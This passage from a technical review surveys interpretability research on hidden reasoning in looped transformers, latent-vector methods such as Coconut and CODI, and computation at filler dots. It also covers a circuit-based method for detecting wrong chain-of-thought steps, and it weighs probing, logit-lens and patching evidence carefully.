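plus any layers outside the loop. Huginn-3.5B, an open language model from 2025, has two layers before the loop (the prelude), four inside it and two after it (the coda). With 32 loops, *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) puts its effective depth at 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132, although the model has only eight distinct layers. Ouro-1.4B, another open model, runs its whole stack of 24 layers four times, which gives 96. Like the bounds on serial steps, effective depth is only an upper limit.

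The two models also receive the prompt differently. Ouro's first loop starts from the prompt's token vectors, and each later loop takes only the previous loop's output. Huginn starts from random numbers and receives the encoded prompt again in every loop, a technique called input injection.

### Looking for steps in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) * 2 and told it to reply with only the answer. They ran 16 loops and read the vector at the last token after every layer, using both the logit lens and the coda lens, which first passes the vector through Huginn's two coda layers.

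After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens showed words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens showed the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. The reverse was true after the first layer, where the logit lens showed mostly digits and the coda lens showed words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only the logit lens might think that the numbers vanish at the end of every loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer uses a different format because its output has to suit both the next loop and the coda.

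To look for reasoning steps, Lu and colleagues used each lens only on a layer where it worked well. They selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should rise in the rankings before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most problems the order reversed around the sixth loop. They say the model might be revising its answer based on the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

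Extra loops also improved accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, when Huginn answered without writing out its steps, it scored 3.11% with four loops, 4.93% with 32, and no higher with 256. When it could write out its steps, it scored 24.87% under the stricter of two scoring rules.

These results are weak evidence against latent steps. Lu and colleagues did not change any activations, so they couldn't test whether Huginn used a readable intermediate result. They also read only the last token, and the model may hold the result at an earlier position. Huginn got 19% of the arithmetic problems right, so some of the 67 correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

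*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows how much an ordinary probe can miss at the last token. Merin made copies of a question that differed in a single digit, so that only this digit could cause differences between their activations. A probe that used these differences identified the digit 92–97% of the time at the last token of Ouro-1.4B. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 15–23% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Since an ordinary probe can miss even a digit copied from the question, its failure to find a computed digit is weak evidence that the digit is absent. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because it may be combining traces of the inputs instead of reading a result the model computed.

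### A walk with every step known

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped transformers on a task in which every correct intermediate step is known. Each prompt describes 16 numbered nodes joined by arrows into a single ring, lists the arrows in shuffled order, and asks which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. Part of one ring looks like this:

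3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9 → …

A four-hop walk from 3 passes through 11, 6 and 2 and ends at 9. The prompt might list these arrows in the order 6→2, 3→11, 2→9 and 11→6, mixed with the other twelve. Training rewarded the model only for the final node.

Sesodia and colleagues trained a linear probe for each hop and each layer to read the node from the vector just before the answer. They trained a second probe on shuffled labels and counted a node as readable if the main probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate. They tested the main probes on rings not used to train them.

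The table shows the layer at which each node of a four-hop walk first became readable in a looped model and an ordinary one, both with an effective depth of 32.

| Model | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 loops | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The looped model needs almost two loops for the first hop and then makes about one hop per loop. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. The ordinary model also finds the nodes in order, but only in its last few layers.

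On eight-hop walks, two of three looped models with 16 loops made about one hop per loop and finished by loop 12, while models with four loops made several hops per loop. The third 16-loop model got 99% of the answers right, although probes could never read the second to seventh nodes. It may have used another method or stored the nodes in a form the probes couldn't detect.

A ring also offers a shortcut, because with 16 nodes, walking 12 hops forwards leads to the same node as walking four hops backwards. Probes of a 16-loop model found all twelve nodes of the forward walk but not the three intermediate nodes of the backward walk, so the model apparently didn't take the shorter route.

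### The same depth without a loop

Sesodia and colleagues also compared how reliably the two kinds of model learned the task. They counted a training run as successful if the model got at least 80% of the answers right at every length from one to 15 hops.

| Ring and learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 loops | Ordinary, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nodes, 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs succeeded | 0 of 5 |
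| 16 nodes, 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 32 nodes, 0.0003 | learned up to 6, 0 and 1 hops | learned up to 1, 1 and 1 |

The ordinary model can represent a solution, since it succeeded in four runs at the middle learning rate. Looping made the solution easier to find over a wider range of learning rates, with about an eighth of the parameters. The evidence for an advantage on the larger ring comes from a single run. Besides sharing weights, the looped model received a marker for each loop and started training from different initial weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight sharing.

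Effective depth also mattered. At the highest learning rate, every model with an effective depth of eight or less failed. A 16-layer block that ran twice also failed, even though its effective depth was 32.

An extra training signal at layers 8, 16 and 24 helped the ordinary model succeed in two of five runs at the highest rate. The model then developed an uneven staircase too, so a staircase doesn't require a loop.

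### Swapping one walk for another

To test whether the model uses the information the probes read, Sesodia and colleagues used a second "donor" prompt with the same ring but a different starting node. In one example, four hops from node 3 lead to 9, while four hops from node 0 lead to 7. After a chosen loop, they patched the original run by replacing its vectors at the last position of the question and the first digit of the answer with the donor's, then ran the remaining loops. On six-hop walks, patching after the second loop was enough to change every answer to the donor's in two of three models. The third model needed a patch after the sixth loop.

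So the model's answer depends on these vectors, but they might carry the donor's starting node or final answer instead of the current node. A stricter test used a donor with a different ring. If the copied vector encoded only the fact that the walk had reached node 6, the model should continue from 6 along the arrows in its own prompt. Only one of five models did this more often than chance, and it did so in at most 19% of cases. The vectors may also hold something specific to the donor's prompt, such as where the next arrow appears in its list. The patching therefore doesn't establish that each loop takes a node from the previous loop and continues the walk from it.

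The evidence is better for models that recall facts from their weights. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) trained looped transformers to answer multi-hop questions about invented facts. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) probed two of these models and found that the intermediate entities became readable in the order they occur in the chain.

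They then intervened on one of the models, using ten-hop questions. At a single position, they replaced only the part of the vector that the probe had tied to the current entity. They took the replacement from a question that had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. For example, suppose the model has reached Lennon in one question and Beyoncé in another, and must still find the spouse's birthplace in both. After the replacement, the model should answer the first question with Jay-Z's birthplace.

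When the replacement came in loops 2 to 5, the model gave the predicted answer in 79–97% of cases, at least 67 percentage points more often than when a random part of the vector of the same size was replaced. When the replacement represented the same entity but came from a question that had reached it by another route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99% of cases. These results are strong evidence that later loops use the entity itself, regardless of how the model found it.

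A loop may fail to use an entity even when researchers can read it from the previous loop's output. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a two-loop model in which the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first loop, but the second loop often failed to combine it with the next fact. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the format the first loop produces and the format the second loop needs.

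### Commitment at the readout

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, was more sceptical about intermediate steps. Lam-Muir trained a new copy of a 30-million-parameter model from Kohli and colleagues' study and applied the output matrix after every loop. The right answer typically ranked first after one loop on one-hop questions and after four on ten-hop questions. The change was abrupt, with the gap between the top two candidates typically changing by 5.8 to 8.0 logits in a single loop. The intermediate entities never appeared in the readings. Lam-Muir concludes that the model combines facts silently and that the decision takes shape only at the readout, where the output matrix turns the state into scores.

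The timing is useful evidence that harder questions take more loops, though far fewer than one per hop. But the entities seem to be missing because of the output matrix. Massoli and colleagues used trained probes to find such entities in models from the same study, and their interventions showed that one of those models used them. Lam-Muir made no interventions. Lam-Muir's paper also withdraws an earlier claim that the state slows down at commitment, because controls showed that the apparent slowdown came from changes in the vector's overall size.

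Lu and colleagues may have missed intermediate results in Huginn for the same reason, since both of their lenses rely on the model's output layers. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the logit lens tracked the walk in only one training run per loop count, while probes usually recovered every node of a four-hop walk. Sesodia and colleagues also point out that Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, which may have made the model less likely to learn a fixed schedule of steps.

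### Cyclic fixed points

A looped model can also stop making progress long before its loops run out. Here is an invented model whose state is a single number. Its first layer halves the number and its second layer adds 3. If the state starts at 10, it changes as follows:

| Loop | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 6.25 |

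The first column approaches 3 and the second approaches 6. Each layer still changes the state, but every loop eventually repeats the same cycle. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call this a cyclic fixed point. They tested four language models. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with an added loop quickly approached such cycles, while Ouro kept drifting even over 128 loops.

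Input injection helps to explain the difference. Blayney and colleagues write the update from one loop to the next as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R

where x(t) is the state after loop t, e is the encoded prompt, and R covers everything nonlinear. In the invented model, A is 0.5 and the injected input adds 3. If A were 1, the state would grow by 3 in every loop and never settle. For a matrix A, the corresponding number is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, which was 0.48 in the looped Llama. This analysis ignores R, and it doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the residual stream.

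Blayney and colleagues also trained small models in which they could set this number directly. At 0.25, predictions stayed stable when the models ran for more loops than in training. At 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

Within each loop, most of the models repeated stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, from its first layer to its last. In Ouro, for example, attention spread information between tokens in much the same pattern as in ordinary Llama models, and next-token predictions improved towards the end of each loop. A loop therefore resembles a pass through a whole model more than it resembles one line of a written solution.

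### Why loops and steps don't match

Once a model has settled into a cycle, further loops add nothing. If it finishes a five-step problem in three loops and then runs for 13 more, those 13 are not extra reasoning steps. Settling also makes a common test unreliable, in which researchers skip a loop and check whether the answer changes. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong in 50 small looped models. They also proved that skipping loops after the state has settled can't affect the answer, even if every earlier loop was essential.

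In these experiments, training determined how many new positions the models solved per loop. The models read a list of reorderings of four objects and, at each position, had to give the combined effect of all the reorderings up to that point. They solved 1.00 new positions per loop with as many loops as list items, 2.00 with half as many loops, and 4.00 with a quarter as many. When the researchers replaced the state at a chosen position and loop, the damage spread to later positions at these same rates, which supports this account of the algorithm.

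The amount of progress per loop can vary even within one model. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a model on walks through graphs and found that it advanced about one node per loop on some walks and two on others. In another model, they froze the weights and trained small linear adjustments to the state entering one extra loop. One adjustment made the loop advance by one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance by two in 98.2%. The same layers can therefore perform different computations depending on the state they receive.

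Recalling even a single fact can take several loops. Massoli and colleagues trained eight-loop models on invented biographies and measured how many loops passed before a person's details were almost as readable as after the final loop. The average was 3.9 loops when the model had memorised 20,000 people and 6.7 when it had memorised 100,000. When they trained models to give the answer after every loop, the details were readable after the first.

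### What later loops add in pretrained models

Pretrained looped models often reach their final prediction for a word early. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of them. In six, the prediction after the first loop already matched the final one for 76–89% of the tokens (words or word pieces) in the answers. Huginn was slower, at 33%. Harder mathematics problems barely changed how the models' states and predictions developed over the loops. These averages cover every token, including many that are easy to predict, so they could hide a few that depend heavily on the later loops.

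Merin found that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on GSM8K without written steps rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came in the second loop, which also improved scores on tasks without arithmetic, so the gain isn't clear evidence of extra reasoning steps.

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested the role of later loops more directly in two Ouro models. Their prompts described four people, four boxes and four colours with lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked two-hop questions such as which colour was in Bob's box. After the first loop, the models answered nearly all one-hop questions correctly, but only 58% (1.4B) and 65% (2.6B) of the two-hop questions. By the third loop, two-hop accuracy had risen to 94% and 99.5%.

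Mu and Wang then copied the attention queries from the third loop into the same layers and heads of the first, but only at the last position of the prompt. A query is the vector an attention head uses to select which positions to read from. Among questions that the models got wrong after one loop and right after three, the copied queries repaired 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from other questions repaired 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Unlike Biran and colleagues with back-patching, Mu and Wang fixed the procedure in advance, so a search over layers can't explain their success. In the smaller model, though, the repair changed only which of the four colours ranked highest, because the model didn't answer with a colour after one loop.

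They also took queries from a scene in which Bob had a different box. The models most often chose the colour that the original scene placed in that box (45% and 48% of cases), and much less often the other scene's answer (13% and 8%). This suggests that the queries carry information about which box to look up. In the larger model, however, 35% of the choices matched the position of a line in the list, so part of the effect may come from position rather than the box itself.

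On natural two-hop questions, the repair was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one. Swapping queries between questions did not redirect the models to a different bridge entity.

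## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

A model can also gain serial steps without repeating its layers, by taking in its own final vector where it would otherwise take in a word. Coconut and CODI, two training methods from 2024 and 2025, work this way:

next input = g(final vector at the current position)

In Coconut, g returns its input unchanged, and in CODI it is a small trained network. A result from the last layer can therefore return to the first layer without being turned into text. After a fixed number of these latent vectors, usually six in the studies below, a marker switches the model back to words, and the model gives its answer.

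Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces those steps with latent vectors in stages. CODI trains one model to solve each problem both in words and in latent vectors, and trains its activations just before the answer to match between the two.

### One problem, position by position

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applies both methods to two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. In one of its problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The crosswords take 10 × 3 = 30 minutes and the sudokus take 5 × 8 = 40 minutes, for a total of 70 minutes.

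The Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each latent vector:

| Latent vector | Numbers from the solution among the top three words |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70 |

(The model feeds back only the first six. It computes the seventh at the last latent position, but the marker takes its place as the next input.)

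The table resembles a written solution, with each pair of numbers just before its product. But it would look the same if the model computed its answer elsewhere, without using these vectors.

### Removing the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the vectors matter by inserting the marker early, after zero to five vectors, and checking when the answer stopped changing. They used school mathematics problems and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, built from statements such as "Every bompus is a wumpus".

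On the logic puzzles, the latent models needed at most 4% of their vectors on average, and usually none. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47–98% of those steps. On the mathematics problems, the latent models needed 23–69% of their vectors. A second test replaced each vector with its average over many problems, which erases anything specific to the current problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, while accuracy in mathematics fell by 6 to 32 points.

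With GPT-2, Coconut scored 98% on ProsQA, against 74% for a model that wrote out its steps. Earlier work attributed such results to a parallel search, in which the vectors hold several branches of the puzzle at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by training models that could answer directly, with written steps, or with latent vectors. On both sets of puzzles, direct and latent answers differed in accuracy by no more than 0.4 points, so the training explains Coconut's advantage over models that answer directly. PrOntoQA also has a shortcut. Always moving to the category with the most subcategories solves every puzzle, and this strategy resembles the lookahead in the small tree model.

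The same experiment makes the mathematics results harder to interpret. Compared with direct answers, latent vectors raised accuracy by six points in one of the four models that could answer in all three ways. In the other three, they either raised it by less than one point or lowered it. Removing the vectors from a model trained only to use them therefore shows that the model depends on them, but not that they let it solve problems it couldn't have learned to solve directly.

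### Looking for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpreted the vectors only on the mathematics problems, where removing them had an effect. They took the ten highest-ranked words at each latent position and searched backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, they looked for 30 and 40 before 70, then for the numbers that produce each of them at still earlier positions.

The search found a complete solution in 93% of correctly answered problems for Coconut on GPT-2, and in 65–71% for the other three models. These figures count any number in the question as found, even if no vector contains it. Without that allowance, the rate falls to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to 8–17% for the others, whose vectors mostly hold results and not the numbers used to compute them. The allowance is reasonable, since the model can read the question directly, but it makes short solutions easy to find,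 because a two-step solution may need only one intermediate result to appear in the vectors. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones.

A control search for solutions to five other problems of the same length found at least one solution only 2–8% of the time. Those solutions mostly involve different numbers, so a harder control would use wrong calculations with the numbers from the same question.

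The search also misses valid solutions that aren't on its list. In a problem about three people's crabs, the expected solution added 36 and 40 to get 76, then added 46. The vectors showed 36 and 46 but never 76, probably because the model added all three numbers at once.

### Checking an unknown solution

When nobody knows which solution the model followed, Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose candidates and test each one by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The procedure goes as follows:

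1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at a latent position as the result of a step. At the third position it is 17.
2. List the calculations that give this result, using numbers from the question, earlier results and numbers readable at nearby earlier positions. Here there are two: 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.
3. Change one number in the question, run the model again and check whether the reading changes as the calculation predicts. Do this three times for each candidate.
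4. Start from the step that produces the answer and work backwards, linking each step to the earlier results it uses.

Changing 22 to 23 gave a reading of 18, which fits both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. Changing 5 to 6 gave 16, as the first calculation predicts, while the second predicts 18. Changing 10 to 20 left the reading at 17, while the second calculation predicts 7. Only 22 − 5 matched all three readings. The later steps were 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

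On 460 suitable problems, this method found a solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one of three tests. That share fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests and 67% when it had to pass all three. The medal problem shows why requiring only one test is too lenient. Wrong answers had a verified solution much less often, by up to 62 percentage points, so a missing solution may be a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

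The method needs single-token numbers and a short list of possible operations, so it wouldn't work on the Lennon question. It also changes the question rather than the vector, so a correct prediction shows that the vector follows a particular calculation, but the model might still take its answer from another copy of the result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational for this reason.

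### Where the steps run out

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) changed the activations directly. They used CODI to train a three-layer transformer on chains of arithmetic in which every intermediate result is known. Each problem is a list of numbers, and the first number is the starting value. Each step multiplies the current value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the first step gives 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The second gives 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves a remainder of 23.

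On two-step chains, the logit lens found the intermediate result (here 37) at all six latent positions. Liang and Pan then ran the model with the second input changed and copied in activations from the original run. Copying them at the marker that opens the latent section, after the second layer, restored every answer. Copying them at the first latent position restored about 80% of answers, and at the second about 70% in the earlier layers. At the other four positions it restored none, even though the logit lens had found the intermediate result there.

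The model had therefore computed the first step at the marker, before it fed back any vectors. But when Liang and Pan changed the model's last input, patching the latent positions never repaired the answer, whereas patching the answer position always did. The model apparently carries 37 through the early latent positions and combines it with the 6 only when it answers.

Both intermediate results were readable in three-step chains. In chains of four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, even when the chain had 31 steps. Giving the model more latent vectors, up to 20, didn't make it work through more of the chain.

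Arithmetic with remainders helps to explain this. With a divisor of 50, if the current result is 3 or 8 and the next input is 10, the new result is 31 either way, so the difference between the earlier results no longer matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge results like this, and the answer depends mostly on the last few inputs. With a prime divisor such as 41, no input merges results. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result disappeared from the latent positions. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task, where they could choose how many operations merged results. The partial route on long chains thus looks like a strategy that works because the early steps have little effect on the answer. Liang and Pan studied only very small models, so larger ones may manage longer chains.

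### The same patterns without feedback

Even when latent positions matter, a readable pattern may not come from feeding vectors back. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared Coconut and CODI with control models that each lacked one supposed cause of the patterns. The pause model goes through Coconut's training stages but has fixed, learned tokens in its latent positions instead of vectors fed back. The mixed-stage model feeds vectors back, but 30% of its training updates come from the wrong stage. A third control was trained only on written steps but run with latent positions.

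They first examined the supposed parallel search on ProsQA. After each latent vector, they measured the probability the model gave to the categories it could reach next, and recorded how often its top candidate led towards the target. In Coconut this share rose from 64% before the first vector to 93% after the fourth, as expected of a search that narrows its options. It also rose in the pause model, which has no feedback, from 65% to 97%, but fell from 91% to 71% in the mixed-stage model, which does. This suggests that the pattern comes from the training stages.

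They next looked for intermediate results in mathematics. The table gives the share of latent positions at which the logit lens showed a correct intermediate result, and the models' accuracy with and without the latent positions. All the models started from GPT-2.

| Model | Feeds vectors back in training | Correct result readable | Accuracy | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps only | no | 28% | 42% | – |
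| Pause | no | 62% | 26% | 21% |
| Coconut | yes | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | yes | 42% | 31% | 39% |
| CODI | yes | 42% | 42% | about 25% |

The pause model had the most readable results and the lowest accuracy. The mixed-stage model did better without its latent vectors, even though those vectors contained correct results about as often as CODI's. CODI's positions alternate between results and other material, which researchers had interpreted as alternating storage and calculation. However, the model trained only on written steps also alternated, though less sharply. The order of the results was equally weak evidence. CODI's first position showed the first result in 64% of problems, but its third position showed the third result in only 15%.

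These controls show that readable results can appear without feedback, so finding them in Coconut or CODI can't establish that feedback produced them. The results may still be useful, because the pause model can also compute at its extra positions. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, removing those positions cut the pause model's accuracy from 27% to 4%.

### Testing influence before meaning

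Aswal and colleagues recommend that researchers reverse the usual order of work by first testing whether the latent positions affect the answer, then finding which part of each vector has the effect, and only then interpreting that part.

A model that loses its latent vectors may reach its answer another way, so Aswal and colleagues also tested the vectors without removing them. They patched activations from one problem into a run on a different one and measured how far the output moved back towards the output for the first problem. On ProsQA, restoring the latent positions had no measurable effect, which agrees with the removal test. On mathematics problems, restoring all the latent positions together had a large effect on Coconut, the mixed-stage model and CODI. On Llama, only CODI still showed a large effect.

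To find the influential part of each vector, researchers calculated the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. On mathematics tasks, removing these directions reduced every model's accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Coconut on GPT-2 had an average of about 127 such directions, out of 768 dimensions. This result also held on Llama. It leaves fewer directions to interpret, but doesn't show what they represent.

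On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions had no effect, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model more often than strongly amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that vectors influence answers to varying degrees and that even apparently unused vectors have some influence. However, they amplified the directions to as much as 100 times their normal strength, so the result shows that these vectors can change an answer but provides little evidence about whether they normally do.

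Their findings about how the vectors change from one position to the next are less robust. With GPT-2, vectors that had little effect barely changed, while influential ones kept changing. With Llama, Coconut's vectors in mathematics also barely changed, yet removing them cut its accuracy from 33% to 12%.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) converted latent vectors into close approximations of a model's activations for written steps, and they call the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning. The vectors may well resemble written steps, but the models mostly reached the same answers without them. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain of thought changed 95%.

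### Reading computation behind rows of dots

Extra positions can hold intermediate results even in models that nobody trained to use them, such as those that answer more accurately when filler text follows the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens at filler dots in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

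They tested the dots' influence using pairs of questions, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 and the age at which Tesla died plus 93. While the model answered the first question, they replaced the stored information that attention reads from the dots with that from the second. With 100 dots, this raised the second question's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carry information about the particular question, but the model also gets much of that information elsewhere.

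For questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the logit lens showed the first number early in the row of dots, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the logit lens usually still showed both numbers but not the sum, so the model had failed at the addition rather than the recall.

The effect also depends on which positions are exchanged. In a test with 50 dots, Brauer and colleagues exchanged only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable, which raised the other question's answer by 65 places. Exchanging the whole row raised it by 70 places, and exchanging only the remaining 41 positions raised it by 12.

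They then tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the layers, subtracted the average over all questions to remove words that always appear, and added up the scores. Among correctly answered questions, the right values were the top two candidates in 35–85% of cases, depending on the model and the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the 50 highest-scoring words but not the question, its best two guesses were right in 82–94% of cases.

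Some of that improvement comes from Sonnet's own knowledge. On sums of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek, Sonnet identified both numbers in 82% of cases. It still identified both in 39% after Brauer and colleagues replaced the correct numbers in the list with random ones, presumably because the list contained the names of the elements. The systems of equations offer no such clues, since they use invented variable names and random numbers. On these, the method found the intermediate value in 82% of cases without Sonnet and 83% with it, so this is the most convincing decoding result.

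Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written steps on the same equations. When the model wrote out its steps, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately. The dots seem to spread the model's ordinary single-pass computation over more positions.

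## Finding the wrong step in a written solution

When a model writes out its steps, readers can often spot mistakes in its intermediate results. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly wrote that 5 + 9 = 14. It then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98, added 7 and answered 105. The right answer is 147, because the model should have added the 7 before multiplying. A reader can see from the text that the second step is wrong, but not why the model multiplied too early.

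Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether wrong steps leave a recognisable trace inside the network. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds an attribution graph for every written step:

1. They replace each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, at most 128 of them active on any token.
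2. They trace the graph back from the model's prediction at the last token of a step and prune it to its most influential parts.
3. They summarise the graph as a list of numbers. Some describe the active features (how many there are, how strong they are and in which layers), some describe the model's confidence in its next token, and others describe the connections, such as the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.
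4. They train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The classifier has no information about what the features represent. It could use the fact that unusually many were active, but not that one of them represents multiplication.

### Labelling the steps

Zhao and colleagues generated Boolean and arithmetic expressions with three to ten operators, and also used the GSM8K mathematics problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step. The generated expressions had a second check. After each step, the model wrote the simplified expression, and a program tested whether its value still matched the original. They kept these steps only if both checks agreed. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number is hard to label.

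Requiring agreement made the labels cleaner but seems to have removed most of the wrong steps. By the paper's accuracy figures, the model got more than 9,000 arithmetic expressions wrong, and each of those solutions should contain a first wrong step. The final dataset has only about 1,900. The classifier may therefore have learned mainly from clear-cut mistakes.

The judge alone labeled the GSM8K steps, and its labels don't match the final answers very well. The model got 24% of the 1,319 test problems wrong, or about 320, but the judge marked about 580 steps as wrong. If there was one solution per problem and at most one wrong step per solution, at least 250 of those steps belong to solutions with the right answer. Either the model recovered from these mistakes or the judge was too strict. When people checked about 700 steps from the generated expressions, they agreed with the judge 84%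 of the time and with each other 87% of the time.

### How well the graphs predict errors

The main score is the AUROC, the chance (in percent) that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50. The baselines used the model's confidence, changes in its activations from layer to layer, or probes.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | Best baseline | CRV |
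|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 |

CRV did best on all three tasks, but wrong steps are so rare that even a good score means many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 steps, it would flag 114 of the 120 wrong steps and about 3,700 correct ones. To catch the same share of wrong steps on GSM8K, it had to flag 80% of the correct ones.

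The comparison with probes is less convincing than it looks in the table. The probes scored between 53 and 56, barely above guessing, and on two of the three tasks the best linear probe read the token vectors before any layer had processed them. These probes averaged over all the tokens of a step, and a probe that gave more weight to the important tokens might have done better.

Zhao and colleagues also removed one group of numbers at a time. CRV's arithmetic score fell from 92.5 to 90.9 without the numbers describing the graph's connections, and to 88.3 without those describing the strength and influence of the active features. The connections therefore add little to what the other numbers already provide.

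The timing of the graph matters more. By the last token of a step, the model has already written its mistake, so the graph may partly reflect a reaction to it. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph one step earlier, before the model had begun the step in question, the arithmetic score fell to 86.0, while the GSM8K score stayed at about 70. These results are better evidence that something in the model's state precedes the error, although the graph could just be picking up that the next step is hard.

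### The same classifier on another task

The classifiers worked much less well on tasks they had not trained on:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best baseline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different signatures. But GSM8K solutions are full of arithmetic, so a signature of failed arithmetic should have carried over at least partly. The classifier may instead have learned what unusual steps look like in one format, which would predict errors in that format without revealing much about how the model makes them.

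### Locating and explaining an error

A classifier that predicts which steps are wrong across thousands of solutions may still fail to locate the wrong step in a single solution. To test this, one would give the classifier a complete solution and check whether it ranks the first wrong step above all the others. The steps after a mistake, which Zhao and colleagues removed, would make this harder because they contain correct calculations with wrong numbers.

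Explaining an error requires finding its cause inside the model, which Zhao and colleagues tried to do for two arithmetic mistakes. In the example above, CRV flagged the second step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached 147. In the other example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9) and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it write −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

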